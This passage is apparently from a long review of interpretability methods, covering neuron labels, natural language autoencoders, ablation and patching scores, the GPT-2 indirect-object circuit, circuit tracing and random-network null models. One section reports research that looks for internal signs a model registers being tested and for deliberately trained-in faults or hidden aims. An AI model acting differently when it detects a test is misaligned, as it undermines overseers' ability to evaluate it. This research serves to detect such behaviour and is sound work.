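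Researchers had applied this kind of test to the cat-and-car neuron before. The article *what are polysemantic neurons* considers the suggestion that such a neuron represents sleekness. If it did, images generated to activate it strongly should include snakes and ferrets, but the article reports that experiments like this found only cats and cars. Cammarata's pool tables and bullet trains suggest that the neuron responds to other things too. The two reports may be compatible if the other pointed objects activate the neuron less strongly, since generated images tend to show only what activates it most. The dispute would then be partly about how much the weaker activations count.

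A blind test could compare the two labels, but only photographs on which they disagree would be useful. The labels agree on most of the photographs that made the neuron famous.

| Photograph | Prediction of "cats and cars" | Prediction of "V shapes" |
|---|---|---|
| Cat with a pointed face, car seen at an angle | Active | Active |
| Cat with a round face, car with a rounded front | Active | Inactive |
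| Corner of a pool table, arrowhead | Inactive | Active |
| Snail's shell, football | Inactive | Inactive |

Someone who doesn't know how the neuron responds should choose the photographs, and someone else should record the predictions before anyone runs the network. The pool table already favours "V shapes", and Hindustan Times says that a snail's shell leaves the neuron inactive, as both labels predict. Round-faced cats and rounded cars would be more informative. Head Topics describes a 30 October revision of the essay, which made clear that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as the feature they share. This account may well be closer to the truth, but it is harder to refute than "V shapes" alone, because it could fit either result for a round-faced cat.

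Researchers could use artificial composites to check whether 90% is a reasonable total, which testing neurons one at a time would not show. They would pick pairs of neurons at random, combine half the examples that activate each neuron in a pair, and add these composites to the examples for real neurons. The people or language models writing the labels would not know which were which.

Suppose, with invented figures, that labellers find one main job in 95% of the neurons that really have one. If they also find one in 85% of composites made from two random neurons, an audit result of 90% is what we would expect if half the audited neurons were arbitrary mixtures, since 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 85% = 90%. If they find one in only 5% of composites, the same result implies that about 94% of the neurons have one main job. An audit that doesn't report how often composites pass can't distinguish these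 cases. Composites may be easier to spot than mixtures produced by training, in which case their pass rate would be a minimum for how often trained mixtures fool labellers.

Offshoots should also count against a description. *NeuronScope* (2026) makes the opposite assumption to Cammarata's, treating the text that most activates a neuron as a mixture of one or more meanings, each with its own label. Adding labels always makes it easier to cover the examples, and so does adding offshoots to one label. The fair comparison is to give both descriptions the same word limit and test which one better predicts activations on new text. If "V shapes" predicts them better than "cats, cars, foxes and pool tables", the single idea adds information that the list lacks.

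"Recursive generalisation" also implies an order of learning, which researchers can test by saving copies of the network during training. If Cammarata is right about "iy", the neuron should respond first to "iy", then to "diy", and only later to "do it yourself", with each new response closely related to an earlier one. There would be no reason to expect that order if the meanings were packed together arbitrarily. If a neuron's final meanings look related but appeared in no sensible order, they would need another explanation.

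The fact that a neuron can be broken into smaller pieces is only weak evidence against Cammarata. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the early layers of the same image-recognition network and split some polysemantic neurons into simpler features. But a genuine V detector could also be split into one feature for pointed cats and another for angled cars, because those photographs differ in many other ways. To choose between the neuron and its pieces, we need to know which the rest of the network uses.

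### Descriptions scored by rebuilding the activation

Most labels describe what a unit responds to in general, whereas a natural language autoencoder describes the network's activations at one moment, in ordinary English. Kit Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in 2026, and Šekrst and Geld explain how it works. It uses two altered copies of the network under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives the list of activations from one layer in place of a word and describes them in a few short fragments. The second, the reconstructor, estimates the original activations from that description alone.

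Training rewards the pair for making the reconstruction close to the original. This doesn't require readable English, since the two copies could in principle use a private code. The researchers therefore first train the verbalizer on summaries, written by Claude, of the text that preceded each activation, and penalise it for drifting too far from that style.

They score the result by the fraction of variance explained, which is

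1 − (average squared error of the reconstructions) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation).

If always guessing the mean gives an average squared error of 100 and the reconstructions give 30, the score is 0.7. Anthropic's autoencoders for three versions of Claude scored about 0.6 to 0.8. Each autoencoder takes its input from a single layer, roughly two thirds of the way through the network.

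Šekrst and Geld object that a description can identify an activation without explaining it. In their example, the first part of a description lists words that activate the state, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second part interprets the state as the network deciding to soften bad news. If the first part is enough for the reconstructor to rebuild the activation, deleting the second leaves the score unchanged. Replacing the second part with a false statement, for instance that the network is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only as far as the new words changed the reconstruction. The score does not depend on whether the network is in fact softening bad news.

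The argument seems right even if the second part makes some difference. A true description of an internal state's function and a false one can point to the same activations. To take another of their examples, "the state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both identify Texas, but only the first would help a reader see how a network got from a question about Dallas to the answer "Austin". Testing only whether someone can find Texas again from the description gives no reason to prefer the first.

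Anthropic removed individual claims from descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Removing a true claim did more damage on average than removing a false one, and removing a false claim related to the text did more damage than removing an unrelated false one, though both trends were noisy. Šekrst and Geld conclude that the score rewards closeness instead of truth, because a measure of truth would penalise all false claims equally. But a measure of truth could reasonably give some false claims partial credit. If a passage is about Paris, a description that mentions Lyon is wrong about the city but still correctly conveys that the passage concerns a French one.

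Their stronger point is that all the claims in this experiment were about the input text, not what the network was doing with it. The results therefore don't support statements about the network's processing, which are the ones that make the method exciting. Even for claims about the text, the evidence of improvement is poor, because the rate of invented details stayed flat during training.

Anthropic's case studies use other evidence besides the reconstruction score. While Claude was writing a rhyming couplet, the description of its state at the end of the first line indicated a plan to end the second with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, rebuilt the activations from both versions, and added the difference to the network. About half the time, the line then ended with "mouse". The evidence for a causal link between the state and the rhyme therefore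 comes from changing the network rather than from reading the description. It doesn't settle whether the original state was a plan, because the added difference may act like an instruction to write "mouse" either way.

The same difficulty is more serious when the description attributes a belief to the network. Anthropic used the method to look for signs that Claude thinks someone is testing it, even when it never says so. As expected, these signs were stronger in test conversations than in ordinary use, and weaker when researchers made the prompts more realistic. This suggests that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and real use. But Šekrst and Geld point out that a state responding to artificial wording or the format of a standard test would behave the same way, so the experiments don't show that Claude believes it is being tested.

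Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise users to look for themes that recur across descriptions, treat them as hypotheses and check them by other means. This works for rhymes, because researchers can change a word and see how the line ends. In another experiment, an AI agent using the method found the cause of a network's misbehavior without access to the network's training data. The researchers could confirm the answer because they had deliberately trained the fault into the network. They have no such knowledge of hidden aims in a network in ordinary use, so they may be unable to confirm a description that mentions one in the cases where it matters most.

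## Evidence from intervening inside the network

Researchers intervene by changing an activation and letting the rest of the network run on the new value. The result can depend heavily on which value they put in.

### Ablation and the circuit score

Ablating a unit means overwriting its activation so that it no longer carries information about the input. Zero ablation sets the activation to 0. Mean ablation sets it to the unit's average activation over some collection of inputs. Resample ablation replaces it with the unit's activation from a different input.

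Setting a unit to zero is the simplest form of ablation, but the value is arbitrary. If a unit's activation always lies between 9 and 11, later units may depend on it as a constant of about 10, so setting it to 0 can disrupt parts of the network unrelated to the behaviour under study. Mean and resample ablation keep such constants and remove only what varies between inputs.

Researchers usually test a circuit by ablating everything outside it and measuring how much of the behaviour survives. The usual circuit score is

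(score of circuit alone − score of fully ablated network) / (score of full network − score of fully ablated network).

A result of 1, or 100%, means that the circuit alone does as well as the whole network. For language networks, the quantity in the formula is often a logit difference. A logit is the number a network assigns to a possible next token before converting these numbers into probabilities. If one token's logit is 1 higher than another's, it gets about 2.7 times the probability.

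In an invented example, the bracket circuit of units A, B and C raises the logit of a closing bracket above that of its nearest competitor. Unit D does the same by a fixed amount on all code, and unit E by an amount that varies. For simplicity, suppose their contributions add up.

| Part | Test input | Average input | Other input 1 | Other input 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units A, B and C together | 3 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
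| Unit D | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Unit E | 1 | 0.5 | −1 | 2 |
| Total | 6 | 3.5 | 0 | 3 |

The full network scores 6 on the test input. The circuit score then depends on the ablation.

| Ablation | Circuit alone | Everything ablated | Circuit score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 3 | 0 | 3/6 = 50% |
| Mean | 5.5 | 3.5 | 2/2.5 = 80% |
| Resampled from input 1 | 4 | 0 | 4/6 = 67% |
| Resampled from input 2 | 7 | 3 | 4/3 = 133% |

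The circuit and the input are the same in every row. Zero ablation removes unit D's steady push, which then counts as something the circuit has failed to explain, while the other methods leave it in place. Both treatments are valid, because unit D is needed to explain why the network writes closing brackets at all, but not how it tells open brackets from closed ones. The score of 133% arises because unit E happens to push harder on the other input than on the test input. Averaging over many other inputs would remove such accidents here, but in a real network the units also affect one another, which makes the averages harder to interpret.

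### Patching and swapping activations

Activation patching uses two prompts that differ in one important respect. Researchers run the network on a "clean" prompt, which it answers correctly, and a "corrupted" prompt, which lacks the information it needs. They then run the corrupted prompt again with the activations of a few chosen units copied in from the clean run. If the logit difference is 4 on the clean prompt, 0 on the corrupted prompt and 3 after patching, patching those units has restored 3/4 of the behaviour.

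Restoring a circuit in a corrupted run is a weaker test than ablating everything outside it in a clean run. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that the restored activations can affect the output through connections that the account doesn't mention. Ablating those connections in a clean run forces the information to travel through the circuit.

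Patching also misses anything the two prompts have in common. Gao and colleagues studied a task in which a network must remember whether a variable in a program holds a set or a piece of text. Both prompts in each pair used the same variable name, so patching could not detect the part of the circuit that copies the name. In their early experiments, patching made it easy for plainly unsatisfactory circuits to score well.

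An interchange intervention tests an account in more detail by making the same change to the account and the network and comparing the results. It comes from the theory of causal abstraction, which treats an account as a small causal system with its own variables. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) describes the two maps that the comparison needs. A state map translates the network's activations into values of the account's variables, and an intervention map translates a change to one of those variables into a change inside the network.

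The bracket account has a variable called the tally. Its state map could round unit B's activation to the nearest whole number to get the tally, so 2.2 becomes 2. Its intervention map could specify that setting the tally to its value for another snippet corresponds to copying B's activation from that snippet. To test the account, researchers run the network on a snippet with two open brackets, but replace B's activation with 0.9, its value for a snippet with one open bracket. This changes the account's tally from 2 to 1, so if the account is right, the network should write one closing bracket instead of two.

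If B tracked the depth of the brackets but no later unit used it, the network would still write two, and the account would fail the test. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such tests in which the account and the network agree. Its usefulness as evidence depends on the maps being simple, since very different accounts can pass if researchers may choose any map, however complicated.

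Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research introduced in 2022, also tests what an account leaves out. Researchers swap activations that have the same meaning under the account, and replace the value of any unit that is irrelevant under the account with its value on a random input. If the account is right, neither change should affect the network's behavior. For the bracket account, researchers would replace B's activation with its value on a random snippet that has the same number of open brackets, and replace the activations of the network's 5,000 other units with their values on unrelated snippets. If the network then stopped closing brackets correctly, either B's activation would carry something besides the tally, or some of the other units would matter.

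### The indirect-object circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known circuit in a language network. The paper studies how GPT-2 small, an OpenAI network with 144 attention heads, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. Across 100,000 such sentences, the network gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The right name's logit was higher by 3.56 on average, which corresponds to about 35 times the probability of the wrong name.

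Their account uses 26 heads and has three main steps. Some heads detect that a name has occurred twice. Others, called S-inhibition heads, use this information to turn attention away from the repeated name. Finally, name mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

Wang and colleagues found these heads by working backwards from the output. They replaced a head's activation with its value on a sentence containing three unrelated names, but only along the direct route to the output, and looked for large changes in the logit difference. After finding the name movers, they used the same method to find the heads that influenced them, and so on. To check what a name mover does, they simulated one attending to a single name. That name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

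To score the whole circuit, they mean-ablated the attention heads outside it, using averages from the three-name sentences. These averages preserve the grammar but not the information about which name is repeated. With only the circuit's 26 attention heads intact, the logit difference was 3.10, or 87% of the full network's. This is a simple ratio that does not subtract the score of a fully ablated network. However, they left all the neuron layers in place, and the network could not do the task without the ones after the first. The 87% therefore also depends heavily on layers that the circuit does not explain.

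Ablation can understate a component's importance. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads that had contributed little before took over the copying. The researchers called these heads backup name movers and added the eight most influential to the circuit. Someone judging by that ablation alone would have concluded that the original name movers hardly mattered, although they do most of the copying when the network runs normally.

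Wang and colleagues suspected that this compensation came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches units off and so favors networks that still work without them. Dropout can't be the only cause, because in 2023 Thomas McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation in Chinchilla 7B, a much larger language network that DeepMind trained without it. After they removed a layer, later layers typically compensated for about 70% of the loss.

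Compensation is one reason to test sufficiency, necessity and completeness separately. Wang and colleagues imagine a network with two identical circuits, either of which can do the whole task. An account that describes only one circuit would have the following results on these tests.

| Claim about the account's parts | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| They are sufficient | Ablate everything else | The behaviour survives, so the claim passes |
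| They are necessary | Ablate only these parts | The behaviour survives, so the claim fails |
| They are complete | Ablate some of these parts, with and without the rest of the network, and compare | The results differ, so the claim fails |

The completeness test takes a lot of computation because it applies to every subset of the circuit's parts. Even counting each head once, 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets and whole classes of heads, and the circuit's results stayed close to the full network's. But when they searched for the worst subset by adding one part at a time, they found some for which the two logit differences were up to 3.09 apart, nearly as much as the whole effect they were explaining. They acknowledged that the circuit failed this worst-case test.

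They also scored a simpler circuit without the backup heads and the heads that push against the right name. Run by itself, it came within 0.1 of the full network's logit difference, while the larger circuit was off by 0.46. But the tests on random subsets showed that the simpler circuit was incomplete. Anyone choosing between the two by the usual score would have picked the worse account, probably because the simpler circuit left out heads that lower the score.

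Wang and colleagues used their account of the circuit to design inputs that should cause errors. If the circuit works by detecting the repeated name, adding a sentence that repeats the other name as well should disrupt it. With such a sentence added, GPT-2 small gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time. The rate was 0.4% when the added sentence used the already repeated name instead, so the extra length was not the cause. This supports the claim that repetition matters, although they note that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit.

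### How far a score depends on method

Miller and colleagues reviewed seven studies of circuits or related causal claims and found that no two had used the same combination of choices. The studies differed in what they ablated, what they replaced it with, and whether they did so at every position in the sentence, among other things. Miller and colleagues then varied these choices for the indirect-object circuit.

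Scores were substantially higher when the connections between heads were ablated instead of the heads themselves. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, and ablating at every token position also lowered scores. The most troubling result was a median score well above 100% for the combination closest to what Wang and colleagues had claimed, a set of connections acting at particular positions. Without the rest of the network, this circuit usually favoured the right name by more than the whole network does. If Wang and colleagues had used this test in 2022, they might have had less confidence in the circuit or included different connections.

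The score even depended on whether averaging came before or after division. In an invented example, the full network's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 2, and the circuit's are 7 and −1. Both pairs average 3, so dividing one average by the other gives a perfect score of 100%. But the circuit scores 175% on the first sentence and −50% on the second, where it prefers the wrong name, and those two percentages average 62.5%.

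Miller and colleagues found the same kind of variation in the real circuit. Scores on individual sentences ranged widely, and a few reached tens of thousands of per cent. A score can be that high when the full network rates the two names almost equally likely, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero. The variation among less extreme scores is more worrying. The middle half spanned up to 50 percentage points, so the circuit matched the network well on average but poorly on many individual sentences. Even with an average of 87%, the circuit may therefore be the wrong explanation of a particular answer. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst cases too.

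They conclude that the best circuit for a set of prompts is defined only relative to an ablation and a measure of success, and they confirmed this on tiny networks whose algorithm they knew. The heads in GPT-2 small do the same things however anyone tests them, so I would not say that the test alone determines the circuit. It determines which of those things count as part of the task. For example, zero ablation counts the components that make the model output a name at all as part of the indirect-object circuit, while mean ablation leaves them out.

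### Effects that the intervention itself creates

An ablation can push the network into a state that never occurs in ordinary use. Suppose a unit's activation is 0 on Python code and 10 on JavaScript. Replacing it with its mean, 5, gives later units a value they never received in training. If the output then gets worse, the cause may be the unusual value rather than the missing information. Zero ablation and random noise carry the same risk. Resampling reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because each copied value occurs in ordinary use but the combination may not.

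Strange activations usually disrupt the network, which can make an account look worse than it is, but they can also make a false account look right. In 2023 Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda described how this can happen when researchers patch a direction spread over several units instead of patching whole units.

For example, in a small invented network, unit P is −1 when a sentence's subject is singular and 1 when it is plural, but no later unit uses P. Unit Q is 0 on all ordinary text, but if it were 1, later units would make the network write a plural verb. Researchers suspect that the direction that weights P and Q equally encodes grammatical number. Patching that direction from another sentence sets P + Q to its value in that sentence and leaves P − Q unchanged.

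| | P | Q | P + Q | P − Q | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular sentence | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | Singular |
| Plural sentence | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Plural |
| Singular sentence after patching | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | Plural |

The patch changes the verb by using information from P, which affects nothing, to activate Q, a pathway that stays dormant on ordinary text. Some other part of the network must choose the verb in normal use, so the patch gives the false impression that the network uses this direction. Makelov and colleagues reported this illusion in the indirect-object task and in the recall of facts. They concluded that a successful patch needs support from other evidence about the mechanism, not that researchers should stop patching directions.

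Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, some of whom had developed a leading method for finding such directions, replied in 2024 that the definition of an illusion was too broad, because even intuitive and desirable explanations could meet it. A direction that truly carries a feature may well include a part that later layers ignore. They also attributed the examples from real networks to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions.

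The reply is a good reason not to reject every direction that has an inactive part, but it doesn't justify the account in the table. In that example, copying P alone from the plural sentence changes nothing, and neither does copying Q alone, because Q is 0 in both sentences. Researchers can run these checks on a real network and see whether the patch has pushed any activation outside its usual range. If it has, the experiment shows what the network can be made to do, but they need further evidence about what it normally does.

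### Circuit tracing with a replacement network

Attention heads are large parts, and many behaviours depend on the layers of neurons that Wang and colleagues left unexplained. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, introduced a method that breaks those layers into features by training a cross-layer transcoder. This resembles a sparse autoencoder but imitates the neuron layers' computation instead of reconstructing their activations. Each feature takes input at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one.

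Replacing the neuron layers with the transcoder gives a replacement network. For a chosen prompt, the researchers then draw an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others as the network produced its answer. The graph directly describes the replacement network, so it describes the original only to the extent that the two work the same way.

According to *Circuit Tracing*, Knowledge Atlas' summary of the method, the largest replacement network had the same most likely token as the original on 50% of prompts. That is far better than chance, since there are thousands of possible tokens, but it also means the two networks differed on half of the prompts.

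To study a particular prompt, the researchers add back whatever the transcoder gets wrong on it. The corrected version always gives the original network's output, but that output could come mostly from the correction, so the match is not evidence for the graph. The method also holds the original's attention patterns fixed, so it doesn't explain why each head attended where it did.

Interventions on the original network provide better evidence. Anthropic's researchers asked a network for the capital of the state containing Dallas and found features for Texas on the route to its answer, "Austin". When they replaced these with features for California, the network answered "Sacramento". This supports the claim that the network used the state as an intermediate step on that prompt, but it doesn't show that the graph contained every route to the answer.

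Anthropic's researchers said that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come mostly from that quarter, so they shouldn't be read as typical. The researchers also judged for themselves which insights were satisfying, so the figure isn't an estimate of how often the graphs are correct.

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* compares the method with an account that researchers had reached in another way. The best of the transcoders trained on GPT-2 small for the study matched the network's token 59% of the time. The test prompt was "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which needs a number above 11. Michael Hanna and colleagues had earlier found neurons that suppress years before the starting year and promote later ones, whatever the starting year is.

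The transcoder also found features connected with large numbers, but the computation was divided among them differently than among the neurons. The most influential feature promoted high numbers largely regardless of the starting year, so it could promote 62 even when the war began in 1790. Another contributed only when the starting year was between 6 and 14. Goodfire thinks the results broadly validate the method, but says transcoders may break a computation down differently from the network. Choosing the features with a single prompt may also explain some of the difference. Still, someone who had only the graph would have described the individual parts differently from someone who had studied the neurons.

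### Networks trained to have small circuits

Gao and colleagues avoid the need for a replacement network by training the original to be easier to explain. In their sparsest networks, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections. For each of 20 simple tasks in Python code, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well with all activations outside it fixed at their means. These circuits were about one sixteenth the size of those in ordinary networks of similar ability.

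In the simplest example, a circuit of nine connections closes quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron detects an opening mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head then uses the first neuron's output to find the mark and the second's to copy its type. Removing the circuits while leaving the rest of each network intact severely damaged performance, so the circuits passed a test of necessity as well as sufficiency.

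Gao and colleagues' bracket-counting circuit shows how much a detailed mechanism can add to a simple summary. The network detects opening brackets, and an attention head averages over the text so far to determine whether to write one closing bracket or two. Describing this as a tally would miss that the same brackets produce a weaker signal as a list gets longer, which would not happen with a sum. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the network would write too few closing brackets after long lists, and it did. They also got the network to write an extra closing bracket by putting an unmatched opening bracket in an earlier comment.

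The description of the quotation circuit treats one of the attention head's internal signals as constant, although it varies slightly. To measure the effect of this simplification, the researchers fixed the signal at a constant value over all the training text, which raised the network's average prediction error by 0.000026. Setting the signal to zero raised it by 0.000147. The inaccuracy is therefore small compared with the signal's total effect, and readers can use these figures to judge whether it is acceptable.

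Even so, Gao and colleagues say that their circuits are not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing. Circuits for some tasks, but not others, met the requirement that activations with the same meaning be interchangeable. Causal scrubbing also requires that irrelevant units be replaceable by random natural values, which was much harder to satisfy in early experiments than mean ablation.

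The researchers defend mean ablation by arguing that unnatural values should harm a circuit much more often than help it, so the test is unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is. This is plausible, but their search selected circuits that performed well under mean ablation. A circuit's success on that test is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they had found the circuit some other way. The successful predictions about long lists are more persuasive because the search did not select for them.

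It is also unclear how much these circuits reveal about ordinary networks. Sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to reach the same ability as ordinary ones, and Gao and colleagues do not expect them to match the most capable systems. The researchers have begun training sparse networks alongside ordinary ones, with a translation between the two sets of activations. In one trial, they changed the sparse network's signal for the type of quotation mark and carried the change over to the ordinary network, which became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. They call these results preliminary.

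### Putting error margins on the scores

Researchers usually report an interventional score as a single number. Asiaee objects that this number comes from a limited sample, and that researchers often check the results as they come in and stop sampling when the results look good. Under his proposal, certified interventional fidelity, researchers state in advance which inputs and interventions the claim covers, then report a margin of error that stays valid however often they check the results.

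For a score between 0 and 1 and a number of tests n fixed beforehand, a standard margin is

√(ln(2/δ) / 2n),

where δ is the accepted chance of error. With δ = 0.05 and 2,000 tests, this gives about 3 percentage points. Allowing researchers to check at any time and stop when they like widens it to about 7. Asiaee also uses a method that takes account of how much the scores actually vary, which reduced the margin to about half a point for the indirect-object task.

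His experiments show how much a claim of faithfulness depends on the strength of the intervention. He took a network that reads handwritten digits and built simpler versions that kept only some of the 512 units in one layer. In each test, he swapped some of the kept units' activations with those from another image and compared the two networks' answers. When each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, the best version with 256 units agreed with the original 99% of the time. When the chance was 50%, agreement fell to 69%, and none of the simplified versions could support a claim of 90% agreement. Calling an account "99% faithful" therefore means little without describing the swaps.

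In GPT-2 small, Asiaee restored the activations of groups of heads from a clean prompt during a run on a corrupted one. Restoring three name movers recovered 96.4% of the behaviour, and restoring 13 heads recovered 97.2%. The three heads carry out the last step, so their clean activations already contain the answer that earlier heads computed. Restoring them can bring back the answer without explaining how the network computed it, so precise margins don't make the three heads a good account.

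The method also limits each score to the range from 0 to 1 before averaging. This prevents a few huge values from dominating the average, but a sentence gets the same score whether the patch makes things worse or does nothing. Asiaee acknowledges that his method can show only how well a chosen score has been estimated, not whether it measures the right thing.

### The "global workspace" in Claude

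Neuroscientists proposed the global workspace to explain conscious access. In the proposed arrangement, a small part of the brain's activity is available for report, deliberate reasoning and flexible use, while most processing stays automatic. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, Anthropic, July 2026) argues that language models have developed something that plays a similar role.

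Gurnee and colleagues' main tool is the Jacobian lens. MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) explains that the lens identifies concepts the network is "poised to verbalize" by measuring how internal activations affect later output, averaged over many contexts. A Jacobian is a table of rates of change. If raising an activation by 0.01 raises the logit for "rabbit" by 0.03 in one context and by 0.01 in another, the rates are 3 and 1, and their average is 2. Gurnee and colleagues call the resulting set of representations the J-space and report that it has all five properties they expected of a workspace.

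The lens measures a rate of change, which describes cause and effect, so it provides better evidence than a label based on what activates a feature. It supports the claim that these representations influence what the network later writes. But it measures the effects of small changes, and a large change may have a different effect. Averaging can also hide differences between contexts, since rates of 5 and −1 have the same average as rates of 2 and 2.

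Some of the five properties are more informative than others. The lens picks out representations by their effect on what the network writes, so it would be surprising if the network could not report them. There is less reason to expect the network to use them in reasoning. To test whether it does, researchers can swap one concept for another in the J-space and see whether the network's conclusion changes as well as its wording. If the conclusion changes, that would show that the concept is a cause of the reasoning, at least on the prompts tested.

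The name "workspace", borrowed from a theory of the brain, also suggests that the workspace has limited capacity, that contents compete to enter it, and that whatever enters becomes available to many specialised processes at once. Each of these claims needs its own experiment, because a network could have representations that affect both its words and its reasoning without having these other properties.

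Anthropic asked two of the theory's developers, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, for comments. Their commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), describes the discovery more plainly, as a reportable part of the activity in a band of intermediate layers. The two exchanged several rounds of questions with one of the original paper's authors while the work was in progress, and some of the later findings came partly in response. Their commentary is therefore well informed, but less independent than a review of finished work.

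Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) introduces the idea of a global workspace through brain activity that people can describe, control and use for deliberate reasoning. Experiments may show that some of Claude's activations play the same roles. But changing those activations doesn't test whether the workspace theory is right about consciousness, so it can't establish on its own that anything playing those roles is conscious.

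## Random networks and rival explanations that fit equally well

An account can pass a test without being true. The method may yield a convincing account of any network, even one with nothing to find, or a rival account may pass the same test. Researchers have found both problems in most of the methods they checked.

### Testing a method on a network with nothing to find

The usual null model is a network with the same architecture as the one under study but random weights. Researchers run the whole method on both networks, with the same inputs, search and scoring, and compare the scores.

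*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) presents this comparison as a statistical test. Researchers score the real network and B null models, then calculate

p = (1 + number of null models that score at least as high) / (B + 1).

If 3 of 100 random networks match the real network's score, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. If none of 20 match it, p is 1/21, or about 0.048, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05. The test can therefore take fairly little compute.

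Researchers can also randomise a single block of layers, shuffle the labels being predicted, or use a copy of the network from early in training. These null models test different things. For example, a fully random network shows whether training matters to the score at all, while a network with one random block shows whether that block matters.

Beating a null model, such as a random network, is only a first step. A network that counts brackets and one that searches for each bracket's partner would both differ from a random network, so the comparison could not show which account is right.

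### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia, a family of language networks with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They compared each trained network with four altered versions, which differ in their weights and in their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent input tokens.

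| Version | Weights | Embeddings | Label scores in the largest network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned | High |
| Random layers | Random, with the mean and spread of the learned ones | Learned | Similar to trained |
| All random | Random, with the mean and spread of the learned ones | Random, but fixed for each token | Similar to trained |
| Untrained | As they were before training | As they were before training | Similar to trained |
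| Noise control | Learned | New random numbers each time a token occurs | Near chance |

A language model wrote labels for 100 features from each autoencoder. It then read passages with some tokens marked and used the label to judge whether those tokens had activated the feature. The score is the chance that a correctly marked passage gets a higher rating than a wrongly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

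In the largest network, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped. They differed more in the smallest network, and Trenton Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that label scores separated a trained one-layer network from a random one. The scores are therefore least informative for the larger networks, which people most want to explain. Trained and random networks were also closer to each other than either was to the noise control on measures of how well the autoencoders rebuilt the activations.

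The features in random networks differed from those in trained ones. Most were active on one token or a few. One feature in a fully random network was most active on "Stark", as in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Its automatic label was nouns for individuals or entities with authority over something. A feature in an untrained network was active on "papers", whether the word referred to abrasive papers, vehicle papers or essays.

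Heap and colleagues measured this difference using the entropy of a feature's activation across tokens. A feature active on a single token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one spread evenly over eight tokens has 3 bits. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained networks but not in the random ones. Only the trained networks had features that were spread over many tokens and still fitted their labels well.

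The paper's January 2026 revision concludes that a high average label score does not show that a feature comes from learned computation. It still considers the scores useful, and it does not claim that autoencoders find nothing worthwhile in trained networks. The title is stronger than this conclusion, which the paper limits to "certain conditions". The experiments covered one family of networks and one collection of text, and the paper repeated the work with several random seeds only for the smallest network.

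Their results also suggest that the label score is a poor measure of an autoencoder's quality. When they gave an autoencoder a very small dictionary, it reconstructed the activations much less accurately, but its features got similar label scores. Someone choosing between autoencoders by label score alone could miss a serious fault.

### The dead salmon and similar cases

In 2009, Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. Analyses that were standard at the time found places in the salmon's brain where the signal correlated with the emotional content of the pictures.

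The mistake was to run many tests without correcting for their number. If a scan divides a brain into 10,000 small volumes and each has a 5% chance of passing the test by luck, about 500 will pass even with no real effect. The simplest correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, so a volume would pass only if its p-value were below 0.000005 instead of 0.05.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* begins with a similar demonstration. It ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a copy of BERT with random weights and looked for correlations between the activations and whether each review was favourable. Several correlations passed the uncorrected significance threshold. Correcting for the number of tests removes such results. Cases are harder when a score is far above chance but a random network reaches it too.

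The paper collects examples from most of the field's methods. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues showed that saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to the output, can look just as plausible after the network's weights are randomized. Other researchers have obtained good results from random networks with probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a label from a network's activations. Circuits have the same problem, as do accounts based on causal abstraction, which matches an account's variables to a network's activations. Together, the examples show that every popular method can fail this way. They can't show how many published accounts are wrong, because researchers who write such papers are looking for failures.

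### When a random network deserves its score

A good score on a random network is not always an error, because random layers keep much of the structure of their input. Heap and colleagues show this for the simplest case. Suppose the activations are a sum of a few features, h = Dz, as a sparse autoencoder assumes. If the next layer multiplies them by a random matrix W, the result is

Wh = (WD)z.

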